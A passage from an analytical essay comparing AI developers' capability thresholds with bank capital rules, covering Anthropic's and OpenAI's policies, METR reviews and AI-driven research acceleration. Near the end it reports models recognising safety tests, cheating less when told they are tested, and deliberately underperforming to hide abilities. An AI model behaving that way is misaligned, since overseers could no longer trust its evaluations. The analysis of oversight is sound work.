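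The total grows 9-fold in a normal year, so it grows 81-fold in two. A developer that achieves two normal years of growth in one year therefore has an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain is twice the normal year's 9-fold gain but equals only about 1.3 normal years of growth, because 9 to the power 1.3 is roughly 18.

The cut-off is very sensitive to what counts as normal. Suppose a company measures a 40-fold gain this year. If the normal gain is 9-fold, the company has moved about 1.7 times as fast as usual and has not met the threshold. If the normal gain is 6-fold, it has moved 2.06 times as fast and has met the threshold. Anthropic uses the 9-fold figure in the current version of its policy only as an illustration. In version 2.1, it put the average gain between 2018 and 2024 at about 35-fold a year, which made the threshold roughly 1,000-fold.

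By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would fit five normal years of progress into one, multiplying effective computation by 9 to the fifth power, or 59,049. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures the time between model generations rather than effective computation, but the two companies have set very different thresholds for the same danger.

### From a description to a pass mark

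Testing a weapons threshold directly would mean helping amateurs build a weapon, so testers need a safer substitute task. For Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic asked volunteers to spend up to two days planning how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had the model scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic judged that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant extra risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable.

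The result was below both marks, but each average had a margin of error of 13 points. The ratio would be above 6 if the true scores were 76 and 12 percent, but 1.3 if they were 50 and 38 percent. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the threshold had been reached.

The thresholds of 2.8 and 5 came from assumptions about who might attempt an attack and how often they would succeed. Staff also had to decide whether writing a good plan is much evidence of being able to carry it out, and whether the volunteers resembled real attackers. Another team could reasonably have made each of these choices differently.

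Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tried to settle more of this in advance. Tests had to leave a buffer, so that a model with six times the effective computation of the one tested would still be below the threshold. The company dropped this rule in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic had also found, in a review of its own compliance, that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish the buffer. Since then the policy has relied on an argument from all the evidence instead of a fixed set of tests.

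Reviewers can agree with the conclusion of such an argument and still reject the argument. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed, but partly because of its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that research has shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys like the one Anthropic relied on. It also says the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

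### Clarifying the wording

Anthropic has rewritten its thresholds several times. In March 2025, version 2.1 split the research threshold into one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and another for dramatically faster progress. It also added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic said it made these changes to clarify which abilities would need stronger protections than those it was then preparing.

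Version 3.0, a complete rewrite in February 2026, removed an implied promise to pause. It also described the research threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, but Version 3.1 clarified in April that it meant doubling the rate of progress.

The two can differ a lot. In the example above, suppose AI tools make researchers so productive that algorithms improve 9-fold in a year instead of 3-fold, while computation still grows 3-fold. The total gain is 27-fold, which is only one and a half times the normal rate, so the company has not met the threshold even though its researchers have become twice as productive. Anthropic described the new wording on its website as a clarification that didn't significantly change the policy, but said in its changelog that it had made "some substantive changes" to better reflect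 the original intent.

In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Under version 3.1, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team make weapons far worse than COVID-19. A model must now be able to replace scarce experts, which is harder, but the threshold also covers weapons only as bad as COVID-19. A model could therefore meet either version without meeting the other.

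Version 3.4 dealt with another puzzle in July. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at 9-fold. AI has doubled the rate there would otherwise have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this doesn't count, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. To meet the threshold, progress must now be double both the rate the company would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause.

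Anthropic acknowledges that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The changes fix real ambiguities, and the company publishes every version with its reasons, which is more than the Basel Committee did in 1988. But Anthropic both defines the threshold's terms and decides whether it has met them. The current text allows it to count expected progress as well as observed progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models.

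### What experts wanted

In autumn 2024, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts how such thresholds should work. The team invited 379 people, mostly from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, and 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). These are some of the averages:

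| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Weak evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and judge | 1.21 |
| Compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
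| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts surveyed disagreed most strongly with the way developers were then setting capability thresholds. They preferred panels that include governments, companies, researchers and the people affected.

The survey's respondents were most divided over whether to use training compute. People from outside the private sector tended to support it as a way to find systems that need further scrutiny, with an average score of 0.79, while those in the private sector were slightly against it, with an average of −0.17. In a public consultation run alongside the survey, 26 of the 45 participants said compute thresholds should only be used together with other kinds, and three thought they were enough on their own.

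The experts also agreed that thresholds should be justified (1.42), but not on how to justify them. For thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, they gave almost equal, lukewarm support to expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis and figures borrowed from other industries. The survey didn't include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results don't show how many participants doubted that they were.

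### Newer proposals

Campaigners for an international treaty have also proposed compute limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Those four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of 1,000.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets the lowest limit, 10^24, slightly below the computation used to train leading models in August 2025, to leave room for better algorithms. Between 50 and 100 existing models had already exceeded it. The proposal would have authorities monitor training above 10^22, which 16 advanced chips would take about a week to reach, so that hobbyists would not cross that threshold by accident. These reasons are sensible, but they depend on how much risk the drafters will accept and how many people they are willing to inconvenience.

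In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a threshold measured in time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve their successors. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. An inspector could check a waiting period far more easily than whether the rate of progress had doubled, although a law would still have to define "much stronger".

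## What happened when AI developers approached their own thresholds?

By mid-2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had models with enough knowledge of biology to worry their own testers. Both companies added safeguards before they knew whether a model had reached the threshold. Thresholds for automated research have caused more trouble, because a company that says its model has crossed one may have to slow down the work it most wants to speed up.

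### Safeguards without proof

After its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic could not tell whether the model gave serious help with biological weapons. On 22 May 2025 it released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections and said publicly that it didn't know whether the model needed them. Nobody outside the company had to approve this decision.

Anthropic had outlined the protections the previous October. Programs called classifiers would screen requests and answers in real time, and slower checks would look for anything the classifiers had missed. Employees would need other people's authorisation to access the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, which a thief would want to copy.

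OpenAI followed in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer, as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for cyberattacks with a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk* forecast that AI would become able to help novices acquire and use biological weapons in late 2025. If that was about right, both companies took precautions a few months before AI had this ability.

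The reasoning behind the best cut-off for crisis warnings also applies to AI safeguards. If releasing a dangerous model without safeguards does 19 times as much damage as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one, the developer should add them once it sees a 5 percent chance of danger, without waiting for proof. In 20 such cases, the one missed danger would do as much damage as the 19 false alarms. In August 2026 a similar precaution proved right within a month, when OpenAI first couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra and then found it.

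These are the best examples of candour in the short history of capability thresholds, because both companies accepted a label that their evidence did not require. But the precaution demanded fairly little of them, since they could still release the models and charge for them, so it is weak evidence of what either company would do if a threshold required it to stop.

### Late tests, a changed footnote and missing filters

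When Anthropic first looked seriously at its own compliance, in October 2024, it found several small failures besides not having established the safety margin. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had also replaced the tasks named in the policy with others it thought were better, without updating the policy.

Another failure that could have mattered more was that some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it reason in writing or make several attempts and keep the best. A model that solves a task 30 percent of the time on one attempt will solve it at least once in five independent attempts about 83 percent of the time. A tester with a pass mark of 50 percent would reach opposite conclusions from the two methods.

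Anthropic judged that none of this had put anyone at much risk, and it was probably right about the models of that time. It was candid to publish a three-day delay that outsiders could hardly have discovered. But its remedies mostly loosened the rules. The company doubled the interval between tests to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse, and concluded that its policy needed more flexibility.

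A change in May 2025 looks more like gaming. Eight days before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, it amended a footnote about which thieves the security had to stop. The old footnote excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one excluded every sophisticated insider, and every insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic had a reasonable case for the change, because a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard for any company to stop. But it could have made that case when it wrote the standard. By narrowing the standard just before it applied, the company made its own test easier to pass, much as the savings and loan regulator did when it cut the capital minimum.

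The safeguards then had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not run on conversations with contractors from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. There is no sign that anybody chose to leave the filters off, so this was an ordinary operational failure rather than gaming or forbearance. Anthropic had made the right determination, but the failure still went unnoticed for eleven months.

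### A threshold that was hard to rule out

The research thresholds came under pressure next. At the time, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how the model might cause harm by pursuing goals of its own and what Anthropic had done about that risk.

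Anthropic (2025) wrote a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which the policy did not require because the company had concluded that the model was below the threshold. On 10 February 2026 it concluded the same about Claude Opus 4.6, but admitted that it was finding it hard to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. It published a similar report on the new model anyway.

Anthropic said the model had not crossed the threshold, but it produced the main document required for a model that had. In practice this was close to a precautionary determination, though the company's official position still rested on thin evidence.

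The automated tests were no longer useful because the models had reached the top of the scale. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Even if Anthropic had picked them at random and all 16 had answered that the model could not do the work, as many as 17 percent of the whole staff could plausibly have disagreed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no, and criticised how it had framed the questions. METR accepted the report's conclusion only because of other evidence.

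The miscount looks like carelessness. The survey was too small to settle the question either way, and its respondents worked for the company that would have to bear the consequences if the answer were yes.

### The rewrite two weeks later

On 24 February Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version replaced AI R&D-4 with a research threshold based on a test of doubled progress, and it dropped the implied promise to pause if the required safeguards were not ready.

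Anthropic gave several reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, so a model could be near one for months without anyone being able to tell whether it had crossed it. Governments had been slower to regulate AI than the company had hoped. One company probably could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone, especially security against foreign states. Anthropic also argued that a pause by one careful company would not make the world safer.

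The point about ambiguity is a good one, because a promise to stop at a threshold is hard to keep honestly when nobody can tell where the threshold is. In place of the promise, the new policy offered regular risk reports covering all the company's models. These reports have revealed a good deal, including the missing filters.

The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic removed an obligation two weeks after saying it could barely rule out a related threshold. That invites the suspicion that it changed the rule because the rule was about to constrain it. This resembles the savings and loan regulator's forbearance, except that Anthropic changed the written rule rather than leaving it unenforced. In April Anthropic added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate, as any company is.

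The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, drew attention in its assessment of the new policy to the incentive not to declare a threshold crossed when a crossing would be expensive. A calculation shows how strong the incentive can be. Keep the assumption that a missed danger does 19 times as much damage as a false alarm, but suppose that the company would bear only a tenth of that damage and the public the rest. The company pays the full cost of a false alarm. Then suppose that the required response is a pause, which costs five times as much as extra safeguards:

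| Required response | Chance of danger at which society should want action | Chance at which a purely selfish company would act |
|---|---|---|
| Extra safeguards | 5% | 34% |
| A pause | 21% | 72% |

Anthropic and OpenAI were less selfish than this in handling their biological weapons thresholds. But the gap between the two columns widens as the response gets more expensive, and the company doing the calculation also decides whether it has reached the threshold. Removing the pause therefore makes the company more likely to decide honestly, but it also makes the decision matter less.

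In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz expects any leading developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way to change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects a developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if the wording didn't cover it. That seems a fair reading of the record so far. The objection to this flexibility is that the policies were originally meant to fix the response in advance, so that nobody had to make such judgments while hurrying to release a model.

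### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The new research threshold had its first serious test within six months. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), covering events up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised the company's public position that Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company was less confident than before in rating the risk as low, because its best tests no longer distinguished between models.

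The remaining measures didn't agree. The report described Model 2, a system Anthropic used only internally. Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model could stand in for the company's researchers, while the released Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. But Mowshowitz estimated that Model 2 was only about a month of normal progress ahead on a broad index of benchmarks.

Anthropic also wrote a private version of the report and let METR read it. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, the central estimate of the speed-up was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic left that admission out of the public version.

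METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. If effective computation grows 9-fold in a normal year, it would grow about 76-fold in a year with a speed-up of 1.97 and 81-fold with a speed-up of 2. No available measurement can distinguish the two. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models at the time was low. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it.

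Reporting which side of the threshold the estimate fell on, but not how close it was, is somewhat like window dressing. This case was mild, since the published statement agreed with what most of the experts believed, and METR could expose the difference only because Anthropic had given it the private version.

The bigger problem is that Anthropic was inconsistent. It treated the biological weapons threshold as reached because it couldn't rule that out, but reported that the automated research threshold had not been crossed even though it thought a crossing was plausible. The policy's wording allowed this, since the test is what the company observes or expects. But a company that took the same precautionary approach to both dangers would have determined in August that the research threshold had been crossed.

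### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was meanwhile conducting a broader investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computation, hiring and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to test the unreleased models itself.

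Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it had risen before:

| Analysis | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
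| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The second row is wider because it reflects different choices of models and different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. METR said most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The 1.4 in the third row could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. If the earlier models were actually improving by 13 points a year but the benchmarks didn't capture it, the true ratio would be about 1.5. METR's other explanation was that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

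Unreleased models made a lasting increase in the rate of progress look more likely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. But the internal models released to staff after that jump kept improving at the faster rate. Mowshowitz also notes that the company's estimates had risen from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation about six weeks earlier to around 1.7 in another's, before METR's figure of 1.9.

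Anthropic's threshold also depends on what caused the speed-up, because the company must compare its progress with what it would expect without much help from AI. METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI is responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so without AI the company would be moving at 1.18 times its old rate. The new rate is only 1.6 times that. By this rough calculation, Anthropic was still below the threshold in October, unless progress without AI would have slowed. That could easily have happened, since the easiest improvements come first.

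In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) came to the opposite conclusion and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra found that the new rate was roughly double the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI was plausibly the cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted findings.

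Cotra also worked out how much faster the researchers must be working. In the earlier example, algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. If computation only triples in a year of 81-fold growth, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computation to run experiments, and AI assistants don't supply more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour.

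Cotra estimated this last step at 4 to 9 times, or about 10 times after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and their closeness to Cotra's estimate may be a coincidence. Still, the calculation shows how employees can feel 12 times as fast at a company that is progressing only twice as fast, which makes a survey about personal productivity a poor way to judge this threshold.

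### The determination of November 2026

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe its risks to investors. Its position changed quickly across these documents:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October | Share registration filing | It might not notice a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
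| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model | The model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress |

The last two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. According to the system card, Mythos 5.2 was not close to replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, so the determination relied entirely on the part of the threshold about the rate of progress.

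Using expectations can give a company earlier warning. A benchmark score shows how good a model is only after the research behind it is finished, just as a bank's reported capital falls only after its loans have gone bad. If AI is speeding up AI research, a company that waits for a clear trend will learn about it a model generation late. Anthropic has admitted that it already missed one acceleration.

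But a forecast is much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models and, Mowshowitz reports, the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers go faster.

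That reason is plausible, and it concerns safety as well as commercial interests. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. As the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, McCandlish is one of the two people who make the final decision on its risk assessments.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Its policy's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development work and using AI to search the records for signs of trouble from employees or the models. The company also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of whether its models pursue the wrong goals, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than all participants in its established bug-bounty programmes combined. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what the determination implied and would report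 further.

These measures are useful if the company carries them out. They also cost much less than a pause, which fits GovAI's point about incentives. In February, under a policy that implied a pause, Anthropic relied on a survey of 16 people to conclude that a research threshold had not been met. In November, after the policy no longer implied a pause, it declared a different threshold met based on a forecast. The evidence was also much stronger by then, so the policy change can't explain all of the difference.

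The share sale gave the company another reason to be frank, because American law makes companies liable for misleading statements in a prospectus. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company planned to sell about 801 million shares of its own at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

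Investors may even have welcomed the news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing to mean that the company's core plan is to have AI improve its successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. Banks don't tell their shareholders that they hope to fall below the capital minimum, but for an AI developer, crossing the research threshold is a business goal as well as a danger.

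### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also has thresholds for AI that improves AI, and they are open to more criticism than Anthropic's. A model reaches the High level if it helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. A model can be far better than such an engineer at writing code and far worse at deciding what to try, so two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether it reaches that level.

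One route to the Critical level is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. If "several" means three, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of normal progress before it could confirm a crossing by this route. With a sixfold speed-up, it would have made 18 months' worth. This requirement works poorly as a warning, because the faster progress is, the more of it happens before OpenAI can confirm the crossing.

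The requirement that the speed-up last is meant to stop a single lucky result from setting off the most expensive response in the framework. Anthropic handles the problem better by allowing expected progress to count, although this gives its managers more room for judgment. OpenAI could keep its high cut-off and add an earlier one that requires only closer monitoring.

### Who checks the determination?

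Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies, or from reviewers whom the companies let in. METR's reviews of Anthropic had real effects. After its criticism of the February report, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR (2026) also reviewed an unredacted copy of the report on Claude Opus 4.6. But the terms varied a good deal from one review to the next:

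| METR review, 2026 | What METR used | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| September, Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and 10 working days of testing | Could review and edit the text |
| October, risk of models pursuing the wrong goals | The private risk report alone | Could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| November, speed of research | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information, and redacted most of the best evidence |

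METR (2026) disclosed the September terms, including that it had approved the final wording. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described the October review as relatively lightweight and said that Anthropic's feedback had not changed any of their conclusions.

In November, METR got the deepest access but could publish the smallest share of its best evidence, probably because more access exposed it to more confidential information. METR negotiated the right to disclose when a redaction affected its conclusions, which prevents a company from quietly removing inconvenient findings. METR acknowledged that readers still had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

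News reports made the uncertainty harder to see. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opened with the finding that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. That is a fair summary of METR's central estimate, but because the threshold is a factor of 2, readers also need to know that a factor of 1.3 would not have surprised METR.

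Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested a review of the August report and urged it to request one next time. METR reviewed the August report anyway, under an arrangement with Anthropic.

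The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed. A congressional committee could examine the redacted forecasts in private without revealing them to competitors, which would answer Anthropic's main objection to publishing them. Anthropic would also no longer be able to choose which parts of the evidence its examiners could discuss.

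## How far does the comparison between banks and AI developers hold?

The history of banking suggests that regulators set thresholds largely by judgment, that firms near a threshold look for ways around it, and that enforcers tend to delay acting. AI developers differ from banks in ways that make most of these problems worse and some banking remedies harder to use.

### Past failures

Regulators who set capital ratios have many past crises to study. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. In the median crisis in a rich country, the government spent 6.7 percent of GDP to stabilise the banks. Output over four years fell short of its earlier trend by about 32 percent of one year's GDP, although other shocks caused part of that.

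Even this record depends on Laeven and Valencia's cut-offs, which they say are "based on judgment". They treat emergency lending to banks as extensive only if it exceeds 5 percent of deposits and foreign liabilities, and they usually require three large interventions before they call an episode a crisis. Emergency lending in Switzerland reached 4.5 percent when Credit Suisse collapsed, and the collapse isn't on their list of crises.

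No AI model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind that capability thresholds are supposed to prevent, so developers have almost no data for calibrating them. The formula for the best cut-off requires an estimate of how common a given reading is before a disaster, and nobody can estimate that without any disasters. The clean record is also too short to rule out a high risk. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 53 percent a year since ChatGPT came out in 2022, there would have been a one in twenty chance of getting through four years without one.

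Smaller incidents help developers set thresholds in some areas. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. Automated AI research has no comparable record of harm. So AI developers depend even more on judgment than the Basel Committee did, and they can't search past data, as it did, for the cut-off that would have given the best warning.

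### Measuring capital and measuring ability

Capital is an accounting quantity, so an auditor can check it against a bank's contracts. Valuing the assets takes judgment, and the savings and loan crisis showed how misleading accounts can be, but an inspector can still read the loan files. Testers, however, have to infer an AI model's ability from its performance, and a failed task may only mean that they didn't draw the ability out.

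The model may also recognise the test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test roughly 76 to 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models in a few months.

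It is less clear how much this changes what models do. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot. A correct description moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one.

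A newer model may be more sensitive to signs of testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence about testing to a task, and Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while the previous version's rate barely changed. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

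Most of this evidence is about how models tend to behave, whereas a capability threshold is about what they can do. A model would have to do badly on a test on purpose to hide an ability, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have seen this in experiments.

Gaming a capability test is similar to window dressing, in which banks make their figures look better on reporting dates. Regulators reduced window dressing by averaging figures over the whole quarter. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use, which is a reasonable equivalent. But a capability threshold should trigger safeguards before release, when there is little or no real use to compare with the tests. Gaming is therefore a bigger problem for AI than for banks, and it could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

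### Who writes and applies the rule

Bank ratios are legally binding, and supervisors can inspect a bank and restrict its business. AI developers write most capability thresholds themselves and judge whether their own models have reached them. The closest banking parallel is Basel II, under which banks with little capital used their own models to report lower risk, even though supervisors had approved those models. AI developers usually face weaker checks, so the banking evidence is a stronger warning for them. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have both sometimes applied safeguards that they couldn't show were necessary.

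A government that took over writing safety rules for AI now would have trouble doing it well. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have different incentives from the public, while regulators lack the expertise and information to write detailed rules. It recommends starting with broad principles, closely overseeing how companies apply them, and moving towards specific rules over time.

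American bank supervision followed a similar path, moving from case-by-case judgment to a fixed capital minimum in 1981. Banks' capital had shrunk for years before then, which is a good reason not to let the case-by-case stage last too long.

### Undoing a mistake

A bank that is short of capital can sell new shares to restore its capital ratio. If a run starts, the central bank can lend to the bank. In the median crisis in Laeven and Valencia's data, this support peaked at 20 percent of banks' deposits and foreign liabilities.

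A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or add filters. But if the developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, other people can run the model and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall every copy.

This makes delay more dangerous than it was in banking. If a missed danger does 19 times as much damage as a false alarm, a developer should act once the chance of danger reaches 5 percent. If publishing the weights makes the missed danger ten times worse, that threshold drops to about 0.5 percent, and current tests can't rule out a chance that small. But a false alarm may also do more damage than this calculation assumes, because withholding the weights means fewer outside researchers can study capable models.

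### Speed

Four years passed between Paul Volcker's proposal for an international leverage ratio in 1984 and the Basel accord of 1988. At the current pace of one doubling every six months, the largest AI training runs would grow 256-fold during a negotiation that long. A fixed threshold will therefore go out of date much sooner for AI than for banks, and AI regulators may not have time to leave a poor threshold in place and correct it after a crisis, as bank regulators could.

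AI companies can revise their policies faster than regulators can revise bank rules. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years. Quick revision helps to fix mistakes, but it also lets a developer move a threshold just as a model approaches it, which a bank cannot do when it expects to miss a regulatory minimum.

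### What banks and AI developers have in common

Caution is a competitive disadvantage in both industries. An AI developer that delays a release for more testing can lose customers, and Congress feared that American banks would lose business under stricter capital rules.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* shows how this affects a safety policy. Anthropic promises to keep at least its ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. But it only recommends that developers across the industry give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. Its old policy presented some of these industry-wide recommendations as promises by Anthropic alone. Basel addressed the same problem for banks with a common international minimum, which is probably the part of Basel most worth copying.

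Both kinds of firm also know things that outsiders don't. A bank knows its borrowers, and a developer knows its training data, its internal test results and the models it hasn't released. Outsiders may find it harder to check AI developers than banks. Researchers compared several banks' risk estimates for the same borrower and caught banks understating risk, but each leading AI developer has its own model, and training a copy to check it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

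Finally, many firms can be exposed to the same failure. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different AI model, and each model has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious fault this year. The chance that all ten are affected is practically zero, but it rises to 1 percent if they all use the same model. The expected number of affected hospitals is the same in both cases, so a regulator who looks at one hospital at a time would see no difference. Bengio and colleagues warn that even separately developed models may share weaknesses, because they seem to process information in similar ways.

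### A Basel system for AI

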